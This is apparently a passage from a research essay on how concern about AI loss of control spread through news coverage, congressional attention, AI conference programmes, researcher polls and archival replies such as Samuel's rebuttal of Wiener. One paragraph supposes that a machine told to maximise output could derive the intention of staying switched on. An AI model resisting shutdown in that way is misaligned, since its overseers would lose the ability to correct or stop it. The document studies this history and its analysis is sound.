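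Mislabelling is a more serious worry than chance. If the one-vote rule was as accurate for loss of control as for military uses, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. Mistakes spread evenly over the years would make the rise look smaller than it was. But the workers did all the labelling after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had made the fear famous, so they may have been quicker to see it in recent paragraphs. Some of the rise may also come from film reviews, since Fast and Horvitz found that AI's role in fiction also became a more common subject. A review of *Ex Machina* can mention loss of control without treating it as a real problem.

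Two other findings make it less likely that the labellers imagined the change. The newspaper's own index keywords, which did not depend on the labellers, link "doomsday" to AI in 2010–2015 but not in the samples from earlier periods. A keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, so this is weak evidence. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on their labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where concern about loss of control became more common too. But Reddit users read and share the news, so the two series are not independent.

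The series starts too late to cover most of the delay. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts. Forty of these mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and by then Wiener, Good and Turing had all published their warnings. Someone would have to search the full text from those decades to learn whether the newspaper reported those warnings.

### What the rise does to each account

The proportional-growth account can't explain why the share of AI articles expressing the fear more than tripled. This result could still be wrong if film reviews or labelling errors account for most of the increase. A researcher could settle this with little effort by having new coders read the 231 mentions with dates removed, and by excluding the arts pages.

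The timing of news coverage is awkward for the capability account. Coverage of AI took off in late 2009, about three years before the deep-learning results that people usually credit. Fast and Horvitz call the cause "unclear", but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks in language and perception, and they quote a 2010 headline about computers that had learned to listen. A defender of the capability account could therefore argue that speech recognition was the advance that mattered. But if the defender had listed the relevant advances beforehand and started the list in 2012, the account would have failed the test.

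Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed earlier work and found that several studies put the start of the large increase later, at around 2014 to 2016. Those dates fit the capability account much better. The studies may disagree because they defined the start differently, as a curve that steepens over years has no single starting point. The late 2009 date is also for coverage of AI in general. Loss of control was mentioned so rarely each year that these data cannot show exactly when fear of it began to spread.

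Fast and Horvitz also note that the rise came after a front-page story about AI researchers meeting to discuss the long-term future of AI at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. This sequence fits the epistemic communities theory. But Horvitz co-chaired the Asilomar study, and he and Fast drew on it when they chose which hopes and concerns to measure. They do not claim that the meeting caused the rise, but the suggestion deserves less weight than if it had come from someone with no part in the event. One front-page story is also a small cause for an increase that lasted years.

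The series does not really test the multiple streams framework, which predicts the share of AI coverage that is about risk, not the total amount of AI coverage. Coverage rose sharply in late 2009, during Barack Obama's first year as president. An analyst could call that a policy window, but nothing connects the new administration to newspaper coverage of AI. The series is more useful for the 1997 window. "Chess" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI in the late 1990s, so the newspaper's readers did hear about Deep Blue, but the sharp rise came twelve years later.

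### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India, and kept 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They looked for language about danger using a program that recognises the type of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one such sentence about AI rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

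Multiplying the two figures gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before the release and 377 after, or 7.6 times as many. AI coverage as a whole grew by a factor of 6.4, so proportional growth alone would produce about four-fifths of the extra articles.

The content of those articles changed more than their share did. Two coders read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences, while others were neutral or described AI as a protection against something else. After the release, AI was the source in about two-thirds. Proportional growth can't explain this change in tone, although much of the change concerned fraud and other abuses of AI. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30 per cent, and some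 of these may refer to loss of control.

Coverage may have grown by less than 6.4 times, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages and miss older ones. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles dated from before the release, which seems too few for a large news site. This bias would have less effect on the change in the share of articles, unless the searches also favoured alarming ones.

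Coders read the Swedish opinion articles in full, and their results separate the kinds of risk more clearly. Of the 74 articles, 31 were mainly about short-term risks such as bias and job losses, 11 were about long-term or existential risk, and 32 were not about risk. The short-term group grew most after ChatGPT's release. *Setting the AI Agenda* reports that no politician and none of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, while one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. In a small country, one persistent person can supply much of the debate, much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneur. The computer scientists' silence on long-term risk counts somewhat against the capability account, since they were well placed to notice what the new systems could do.

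More coverage does not necessarily bring an issue closer to the agenda. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. A recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability". In Kingdon's terms, readers who think a development is inevitable may see it as a condition to live with rather than a problem for governments to solve.

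### Comparing countries

The fullest international figures come from Allaham and colleagues, who collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 that reported harm or possible harm. Of these, 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks, a category that included human extinction, loss of control and AI systems whose aims conflict with people's. Half mentioned harms to society such as job losses and political manipulation.

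The 7.24 per cent is a share of articles about harm, and is equivalent to about 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles. The example threshold for recognition by the press was 5 per cent of AI articles, with the risk appearing in the headline or first paragraph, whereas Allaham and colleagues counted a mention anywhere. GPT-4o identified at least 70 per cent of the existential-risk examples in a test, so even if it missed 30 per cent of the relevant articles, the true figure would be only about 4 per cent. By that threshold, the press in this sample had not recognised AI risk by late 2024, despite ChatGPT, the open letters and an international summit. Particular newspapers may have recognised it, and the sample leaves out most of those that charge for access.

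Existential risk had the largest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent each, and the smallest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1 per cent of their articles about harm, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 per cent. These differences are modest for places with very different politics. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, likewise found that a narrative of AI against humanity, including extinction and loss of control, was about equally prominent in 836 English and 826 Spanish news items. They took at most 100 items from each source, so their data allow a comparison between languages but can't show whether coverage grew.

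The capability account predicts this similarity between countries, because the same AI systems were available almost everywhere. But newspapers in many countries also print the same agency stories and quote the same few experts, which would produce similar coverage whatever prompted the stories. A researcher could remove reprinted text and see whether the similarity remains.

The choice of categories can change the result as much as the choice of denominator. Allaham and colleagues' six-country study put 20 per cent of the American articles in a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This share is far above 7 per cent because the category also covers ordinary unreliability. In left-leaning outlets, the articles in this category were mostly about chatbots with weak safeguards, while in right-leaning outlets they were mostly about machines that might destroy humanity,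 so two newspapers could have the same score while discussing quite different dangers.

| Study | What the share measures | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | AI and risk words in one article | All *Wall Street Journal* articles | 0.31% in 2016, 7.70% in 2025 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Danger-related language | AI articles on 18 sites | 37.7% before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |
| *Setting the AI Agenda* | Long-term risk as a core argument | Swedish opinion articles about AI | 15%, 2000–2023 |
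| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Existential risk | AI articles that report a harm | 7.2%, 2022–2024 |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Safety, failures and limitations | American AI articles that report a harm | 20%, 2022–2024 |

### Testing who leads and who follows

A news series can show that coverage rose, but not whether it moved politicians or followed them. A lead-and-lag test asks whether one group's attention in past weeks helps to predict another's attention now. For Congress, the public and the press, the equation could be:

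C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

Here C(t) is the number of messages about AI that members of Congress post in week t, P is the number from the public and N is the number of news articles. If p₁ and p₂ are reliably different from zero, the public's past messages help predict C(t) even after accounting for the news and Congress's own messages in the previous two weeks. Statisticians then say that the public "leads" Congress. Similar equations for P and N test the other directions.

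Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, ran a test of this kind on data from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*. He found that public attention to AI led congressional attention, but not the reverse. Past public attention explained about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention. The newspaper's lead over Congress was weaker and could have been due to chance.

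He also compared the groups within the same week. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, congressional messages were 22 per cent above their average, but when congressional messages rose by one standard deviation, public messages were only 2 per cent above theirs. Much of this contrast may reflect arithmetic rather than one-way influence, because a handful of messages a week fluctuates far more, in percentage terms, than 31,000 do. The two associations were about equally statistically significant, as we would expect if they were the same correlation measured in both directions. The evidence that the public came first therefore has to come from the test with past weeks.

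Schiff then repeated the tests for three ways of talking about AI. The public led Congress on innovation and the economy, but he found no significant effect for ethics or for competition with other countries. Yet ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, while the public's share rose only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Something other than the people using the hashtag probably drove the change in Congress. It could have been an expert network, as Haas would suggest, but Schiff did not measure one. The result for ethics is also only weak evidence that the public had no effect, because Congress sent few messages about ethics and the estimated same-week effect was still 13 per cent.

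The study is useful for research on AI risk only as a model to copy, because its ethics category combines bias, privacy, inequality and safety, and the period it covers ends before AI risk received much political attention. People who post about AI under a hashtag are also more likely to be young, male and highly educated than the population they are taken to represent.

Even a clear lead would not prove that one group influenced another. Suppose a company releases a new model on a Monday. Enthusiasts post about it that day, newspapers cover it on Wednesday, and congressional offices, which need approval for their statements, respond the following week. The public would appear to lead the press, and the press to lead Congress, although all three were reacting to the model. Anticipation can also reverse the apparent order. If a committee announces a hearing two weeks ahead, people may discuss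 it before most members mention it, and the test would show the public leading Congress even though Congress planned the event. Schiff warns that his same-week results leave out focusing events and other outside influences, and that his methods provide only limited support for causal claims.

Adding a list of AI releases and scheduled hearings to the equation can address some of these problems. If the public's lead then disappears, the releases or hearings were probably responsible, and releases would favour the capability account. If the lead persists in weeks without either, influence becomes more plausible. Following individuals also helps. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025) combined repeated surveys of the same Dutch people with an analysis of news about ChatGPT to relate what people had read to later changes in their opinions. But people still choose what to read,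 and someone who is becoming worried may seek out worrying articles.

These tests need frequent data, which limits them to recent years. Fast and Horvitz found fewer than eight mentions of losing control of AI a year, so a weekly series for 1986 to 2016 would consist mostly of zeros. A yearly series would have only thirty points, too few to separate the influence of the press from the influence of new AI systems.

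## Reading conference programmes and polls of AI researchers

Conference programmes come out at most once a year, too seldom for lead-and-lag tests, but they show which subjects a field's organisers admitted and how prominently they placed each one. Polls show what researchers believed, whether or not anyone wrote a paper about it.

### Why the place on the programme matters

An AI conference has several kinds of slot, which citation counts don't distinguish. Organisers choose a handful of keynote speakers, who address everyone. Referees choose the papers for the main track. Volunteers propose and run the workshops, which are smaller meetings on one subject. An evening panel needs little more than a free room.

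Keynotes are better evidence of conference organisers' priorities than papers are, because keynote slots are scarce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014. At that scale, one more paper displaces almost nothing, but a keynote on AI risk still takes the place of a keynote on something else.

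Whether a field seems to have noticed a subject can therefore depend on whether workshops are counted alongside the main track. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers and concluded that ethical issues had been missing from the main tracks of the leading AI conferences for decades, though they accepted that there had been workshops and seminars on ethics. Later counts also differ on this point. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers and tutorials that appeared in the proceedings, whereas *Whose Safety?* left workshops out. If a subject moves from workshops into the main track, a count that excludes workshops will show faster growth than one that includes them.

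### A coding scheme

Coders give each item on a programme three codes:

- **Subject.** An item is mainly about AI risk if it would lose its purpose were nobody worried about AI systems escaping control or causing a catastrophe.
- **Stance.** The item treats the risk as a problem worth work, rejects it or takes no side.
- **Rank.** The ranks are keynote or presidential address, main-track paper or invited panel, workshop, and informal event.

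Each rank of session needs its own count, because nobody can say how many workshops equal a keynote. Most difficulties arise in assigning the subject code, so the rules for borderline items have to be written down before coding starts.

| Borderline item | Counts as AI risk if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics (building moral rules into machines) | The rules should restrain a system that people might be unable to stop | Ethics |
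| Robustness | The feared failure is a system that pursues the wrong goal, resists correction or causes a catastrophe | Reliability |
| Military use | A weapon might act or escalate against its operators' wishes | Weapons policy |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) | The stated aim is to detect hidden goals or deception | Understanding models |
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | The researcher decided beforehand to include deliberate misuse | Misuse |

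These rules are stricter than those in *Whose Safety?*, which counts general interpretability work as safety, even when it studies toy models. Attacks that fool a language model also count as safety there, while attacks that fool a narrow vision system count as reliability.

The stricter rules could decide whether AI researchers reached the example threshold of 1 per cent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 178 (8 per cent) fall under the topics closest to AI risk: supervising systems that people struggle to check, the theory of goal-seeking agents, control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. If the mix was the same in 2025, these topics made up about 0.5 per cent of all papers that year. Adding the 398 papers on alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their makers intend, raises the figure to about 1.7 per cent. Whether the threshold was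 met therefore depends on how many of the alignment-training papers a coder accepts.

Coders will disagree about what a paper is "mainly" about. When two language models judged whether safety or ethics was central to a paper or only a side note, they agreed 85 per cent of the time. But most papers were judged to treat it as central, so much of this agreement could have come from chance. After a standard correction for chance, agreement was only moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect).

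Coding titles and abstracts is safer than coding full papers. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, the NeurIPS conference first asked authors for statements on the broader impact of their work in 2020. A search of full texts would find a jump in concern that year, even if authors were only following the new rule.

### Dated examples from three meetings

IJCAI, an international AI conference, has met since 1969. AAAI, the main American AI association, has held a conference since 1980, and NeurIPS, which began in 1987, is the largest machine-learning conference. All three conferences included some discussion of the effects of AI long before they had anything called a safety track.

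In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, published in the main IJCAI proceedings in 1973, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when various products would arrive and whether they would be desirable. The main track at AAAI in 1994 included a paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on software agents that avoid doing harm. In one of their examples, an agent told to free some disk space deletes files that nobody can replace. The instruction leaves out what its author wanted, which is the fault Wiener had described. But nobody in the example loses control of anything important, so the paper belongs under machine ethics.

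| Year | Meeting | Item | Rank | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | IJCAI | Firschein and colleagues on AI's effects on society | Main track | Social effects |
| 1994 | AAAI | Weld and Etzioni on harmless software agents | Main track | Machine ethics |
| 2009 | IJCAI | AAAI's study of long-term AI futures | Invited panel | Partly AI risk |
| 2013 | IJCAI | Stuart Russell and others on what happens if AI succeeds | Panel | AI risk |
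| 2015 | AAAI | AI and ethics | Workshop | Ethics, with some AI risk |
| 2016 | AAAI | Thomas Dietterich on robust AI | Presidential address | Mostly reliability |
| 2016 | NeurIPS | Reliable machine learning "in the wild" | Workshop | Mostly reliability |
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Aligned AI | Workshop | AI risk |
| 2019 | AAAI, IJCAI | AI safety | Workshops | Mixed |
| 2023 | AAAI | Safe and robust AI | Special track | Mostly reliability |
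| 2025, 2026 | AAAI | AI alignment | Special track | Mixed, with more AI risk |

The date of the first safety workshop depends on the rules for what counts as one. At AAAI's ethics workshop in January 2015, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a paper on machines that let people correct them or switch them off. That paper is plainly about AI risk, but the workshop as a whole was not. The 2016 NeurIPS workshop dealt largely with systems that meet unfamiliar data. Under these rules, the 2017 workshop on aligned AI is therefore the earliest clear case of the three.

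Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped to organise both NeurIPS workshops, which is weak support for the epistemic communities theory.

A workshop is also weaker evidence now than in 2015. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) reports that every leading AI conference had come to include at least one workshop, tutorial or track on ethics each year.

Tracks are easier to date because the proceedings name them. AAAI (2024) published that year's papers in 21 issues, each listing its tracks. If "safe and robust AI" counts, AAAI has had a safety track every year since 2023 and meets a three-year requirement, but if only the alignment track counts, it cannot meet that requirement before 2027.

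### What has been counted

Prates and colleagues provide the longest series. Their yearly figures for AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS up to 2017 add up to 111 keyword matches in 21,411 papers, about 0.5 per cent. The series cannot be used to date the recognition of AI risk, because their 28 keywords include "privacy", "workforce" and "law" but not "safety", "alignment" or "superintelligence". They dropped "control" because in robotics it usually refers to ordinary control systems. AAAI's one match for 1994 is probably Weld and Etzioni's paper, whose title begins "The First Law of Robotics".

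Searching titles alone also misses a great deal, because when one of the ethics keywords appeared in an abstract, it appeared in the title only about 12 per cent of the time.

Recent trends look different depending on how broadly papers are counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted papers using keywords for "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, explainability, security and safety. The share of such papers at four general AI conferences was about 8 per cent in 2025 and had been roughly flat since 2019. *Whose Safety?* found that the share of papers concerned with the safety of highly capable systems rose thirteenfold over nearly the same period. Both findings can be right, because safety work can grow within a broader category whose total share stays constant. The flat 8 per cent therefore does not support the proportional-growth account of AI risk.

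Nobody seems to have counted keynotes, panels or workshops about AI risk at any of the three meetings, or main-track papers about it before 2019. *Whose Safety?* does not cover IJCAI, which has the longest record of the three. At ten seconds a title, one person could read all 21,411 titles up to 2017 in about 60 hours, and then look up the abstracts of the promising ones.

### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

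In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Etzioni, Dietterich and Andrew Ng. AAAI asked the panel to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI and to consider whether research needed guidelines.

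According to Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the members worked in three subgroups:

- **Pace, concerns and control** dealt with popular fears and hopes, including the intelligence explosion.
- **Shorter-term challenges** dealt with privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminal or hostile uses of AI.
- **Ethical and legal issues** dealt with liability, weapons, medical decisions and machines that imitate emotion.

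The panel met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009, after several months of email and telephone discussions. The meeting made front-page news, but the panel's conclusions were mostly calm. It expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The first subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The panel also agreed that more research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some members wanted "intelligence explosion" properly defined so that researchers could study how likely it was.

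IJCAI (2009), a major conference, gave the results a one-hour invited panel on 15 July, with six members of the study as speakers.

#### Recognition or dismissal

This arguably counts as recognition. The president of the field's main association spent a year on the subject and recruited some of the field's best-known researchers. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traced a successor project of the same name, which plans a report every five years for a century, back to the panel. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) reported that the project's organisers were still discussing it at IJCAI's delayed 2020 meeting.

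The case that the panel dismissed AI risk is stronger, because it recommended giving the radical outcomes less attention. The lasting result was a study of AI's effects on society in general. No final report appears to have followed, and Horvitz and Selman reprinted the interim report three years later (*Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, 2012). The panel counts as attention to AI risk, with "rejects" as its stance. Its call for research on verification is a partial exception, since that research could have led to work on AI risk under another name.

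This gives some support to the reasoned-dismissal account, which predicts that panels will answer the warnings long before the share of papers rises. The support would be stronger if the panel had given its reasons. The interim report mentions a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but hardly explains it. The closest it comes to giving a reason is a remark that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

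Selman's later explanation, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* from about five years afterwards, favours the capability account. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. He reported that many researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. This is one man's recollection, but he co-chaired the panel, and his reason for the change matches the doubt about progress recorded in 2009.

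### What researchers said when asked

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial" and a few "overwhelming".

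The result is genuine, but the article gives few details of the method. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear even whether Michie ran the poll. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) largely settles this from archives. Michie had used the same questionnaire in June 1972 at a small meeting on the social implications of AI at Villa Serbelloni in Italy, where he gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. Nobody has established how he chose the 67 or how many of them answered the takeover question.

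Even so, the poll is awkward for any account in which early AI researchers had never considered the danger or nearly all rejected it. They also thought they had time. Muehlhauser (2016) gives the forecasts for machines with adult human intelligence:

- 27 per cent expected them within 20 years
- 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years
- 42 per cent expected them later still.

People who believe that a danger is substantial but decades away may well work on something else, as the capability account would predict.

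Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey of such forecasts before 2005 other than the 1972 poll, so opinion could have changed a lot in those 33 years without any survey recording it. Comparing the 1972 poll with the sceptical panel of 2009 suggests that worry may have declined in between, but one president chose the panel's 25 members, which makes it a poor substitute for a second poll.

#### Comparing 1972 with recent surveys

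A much larger survey in October 2023 received 2,778 replies from people who had published at six leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These shares are similar to the half who saw more than a negligible risk in 1972, but the similarity does not by itself show that nothing had changed in fifty years.

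The polls' wording prevents a direct comparison. Someone could expect machines to take over human affairs without expecting anyone to die. We also don't know what respondents meant by "substantial". The median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent. If 5 per cent is substantial, at least half of the 2023 sample saw a substantial risk, but if the word needs 25 per cent, far fewer did. Wording also mattered within the 2023 survey, where the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

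Sampling is as much of a problem. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to several groups, including people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI that Müller organised. Respondents overall put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 18 per cent on average, but those from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors put it at 8 per cent. In the 2023 survey, only about 15 per cent of the people contacted replied. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, a true figure of 25 per cent would appear as 40 per cent.

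The most useful comparisons are between surveys that repeat a question. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers estimated the chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for instance human extinction. The first two surveys sampled authors from the same two conferences.

| Year | Replies | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted more priority for AI safety research |
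|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |

The median estimate of the danger did not change, though a median may not reflect changes at the extremes, and people tend to give round numbers. Support for more research rose by 21 percentage points. The question about research is closer to the definition of recognition, because it concerns whether the problem deserves attention. But it covered research on any risk from AI, so some of the increase may reflect worries about unreliable or unfair systems.

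Nearly all the increase in the share of researchers who want more work on safety came before the 2022 survey closed that August, three months before ChatGPT's release. A capability account based on ChatGPT therefore cannot explain it, though one that includes GPT-3 could. The proportional-growth account cannot explain any of the increase, since the size of the field should not affect that share.

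### Papers that never reached a programme

A conference programme lists only what the organisers accepted. If it contains nothing on AI risk, there may have been no submissions on the subject, or the referees may have rejected them all. A lack of submissions would suggest that authors weren't interested, while rejections could be evidence of reasoned dismissal or of prejudice.

When a conference receives few papers on AI risk, it is hard to tell whether their absence from the programme is due to chance or unfair treatment. Suppose a conference accepts one paper in five and treats papers on AI risk like any others. If it receives five such papers, there is a 33 per cent chance that it will accept none. That chance falls below 5 per cent only with 14 or more submissions. For most years before 2015, a researcher would need to know of a surprisingly large number of rejected papers before an empty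 programme became suspicious.

Specialist venues can also draw papers away from general AI conferences. AAAI co-founded a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018. The effect appears small for recent safety research, since only 63 of the 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared at the three ethics conferences it covered. It could be larger for machine ethics.

Conference programmes leave out meetings that were planned but never held. Michie tried to hold a second meeting on the social implications of AI in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but Powell found that Michie could not secure the money or the participants. A historian who had only the programmes from those years would conclude that nobody had tried to hold such a meeting.

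ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, partly remedies this for recent years by publishing the papers it rejects along with their reviews. A researcher can apply the coding scheme to every submission, compare the acceptance rate for papers on AI risk with the rate for the rest, and read the referees' objections. Evidence for earlier decades would have to come from surviving referee reports and private letters.

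## Using archives, letters and published replies

If the conference programmes of the 1970s contain nothing on AI risk, AI researchers may never have come across the warnings, may have seen them and given them no further thought, or may have read them and decided they were wrong. Only documents from the period can show which, because people who know the outcome often remember reasons they did not have at the time.

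### Unseen, ignored or rejected

A warning was unseen if it could not have reached the audience. Wiener's 1949 essay for *The New York Times* is a clear case, since Markoff (2013) wrote that its vision "never saw the light of day".

Showing that someone ignored a warning is harder. A researcher must prove that the person encountered it, using evidence such as a letter, an attendance list or a marked copy, and then show that they didn't mention it where a comment would have been natural.

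Evidence that a warning was rejected must include a dated document that gives a reason for rejecting the warning itself. An objection to the phrase "thinking machine" is not enough, because it doesn't address whether such a machine could take control.

Rejections of the warnings, especially by leading researchers, would support the reasoned-dismissal account. The capability account predicts that people saw the warnings and set them aside, and the best evidence for it would be a remark that machines were still too weak to matter. The epistemic communities theory predicts that officials had not seen the warnings, because no network of experts had passed them on. Evidence that officials saw and believed the warnings but dropped the matter for lack of a workable measure would support the multiple streams framework. The proportional-growth account doesn't favour any of these histories, because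 it predicts only that the mixture stays the same as the field grows.

### Turing's radio talks

Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951 about machines that might surpass people. Many people could have heard them, but neither appeared in print before he died in 1954.

*Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July, is the better documented of the two. A typical broadcast on that station had about 90,000 listeners in 1949, and academics were over-represented among them (Jones 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In a passage quoted by Gonçalves (2023, *Irony with a Point*), Turing said that a thinking machine might outthink us, that we would feel humbled even if we could still turn off its power, and that the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote".

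The other talk, the "heretical theory", was broadcast on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC's Home Service made in Manchester, according to the summary of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. Popular Home Service programmes drew a few million listeners, but a panel discussion like this probably drew far fewer.

Jones found only one review of the May talk, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong wrote that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it seemed to rest on a misuse of words, not because it frightened him. He had noticed the fear and put it aside, but he objected to the use of the word "think", so he was not rejecting the warning.

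The computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote to Turing immediately after hearing the talk. According to the catalogue entry for his copy, Bodleian Libraries' *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951*, the letter discusses thinking machines in general, the Manchester computer and Strachey's draughts program. The entry doesn't mention danger. If the letter doesn't either, Strachey is a good example of someone who heard the warning but was more interested in building the machine. But a two-sentence catalogue summary could easily omit a remark about machines taking over, so a researcher has to read the original at King's College, Cambridge (Turing Archive's *AMT/D/5*).

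Gonçalves describes an earlier public quarrel, in 1949, which began when Turing told *The Times* that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect "on equal terms". Three days later the paper printed a letter from a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, who urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and raised the possibility that machines could be hostile. The *British Medical Journal* wrote that Turing had probably not meant his remark about machines writing sonnets "to be taken too seriously". Treating Turing as a joker is a fourth kind of response, and a researcher should code it separately because a reader who laughs has noticed the idea without giving a reason against it.

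Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant to warn anyone. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own position, and believes Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more widely. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking the fear of runaway machines, and Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the takeover passages "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. If any of them is right, 1951 is a doubtful starting date for measuring the delay, and the figure of 72 years from Turing's talk to action in Washington is too high.

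### Samuel's refutation of Wiener

There is no doubt that people heard Wiener. His article began as a lecture to American scientists in late 1959, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". *Science* printed the article in May 1960. Four months later it printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, whose own draughts program had learned to beat him. The extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* show the main steps of his argument:

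1. A machine has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone did not put in.
2. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.
3. It therefore cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

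This reply is a good answer to the idea that a machine might decide on its own to turn on its makers, but a poor one to Wiener, whose article had already dealt with the first step. In his example, a machine with no will of its own bankrupts its bottle factory by doing exactly what its owner asked.

In his second step, Samuel also concedes more than he seems to have noticed. A machine ordered to maximise output might derive the subsidiary intention of staying switched on, which is close to the argument Omohundro made in 2008. The fourth step would not have troubled anyone who already thought of the brain as a kind of machine, as Turing did.

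British listeners had heard both sides of this argument nine years earlier. Turing's May talk was one of a series of five by computer pioneers. Jones shows that the first three speakers disagreed about the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman thought it needed "to be received with some reserve", because a programmer often can't predict what a complex program will do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order, but added that we may not know what we are doing when we give the order. Samuel therefore had a respectable reason for rejecting the warning, but other experts had already disputed it in public.

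#### Samuel in 1981

Computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory show that Samuel still held this view two decades later. In March 1981 he wrote to P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, enclosing comments on an essay Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. In the drafts (Samuel, 1981), Samuel approved of that essay, in which Wiener held that a machine endangers people only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He contrasted it with the 1960 article, which he considered evidence of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

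The drafts are hard to reconcile with the capability account. Samuel knew that computers had improved far more than Wiener had expected, and he anticipated chips with a million circuit elements. He supposed that these advances would have greatly increased Wiener's fears, but they did not change his own. We would expect this if his reason for rejecting the warning did not depend on machines being weak. A defender of the capability account could correctly reply that no computer of 1981 was anything like a general intelligence, but Samuel's argument, taken literally, would also apply to one that was.

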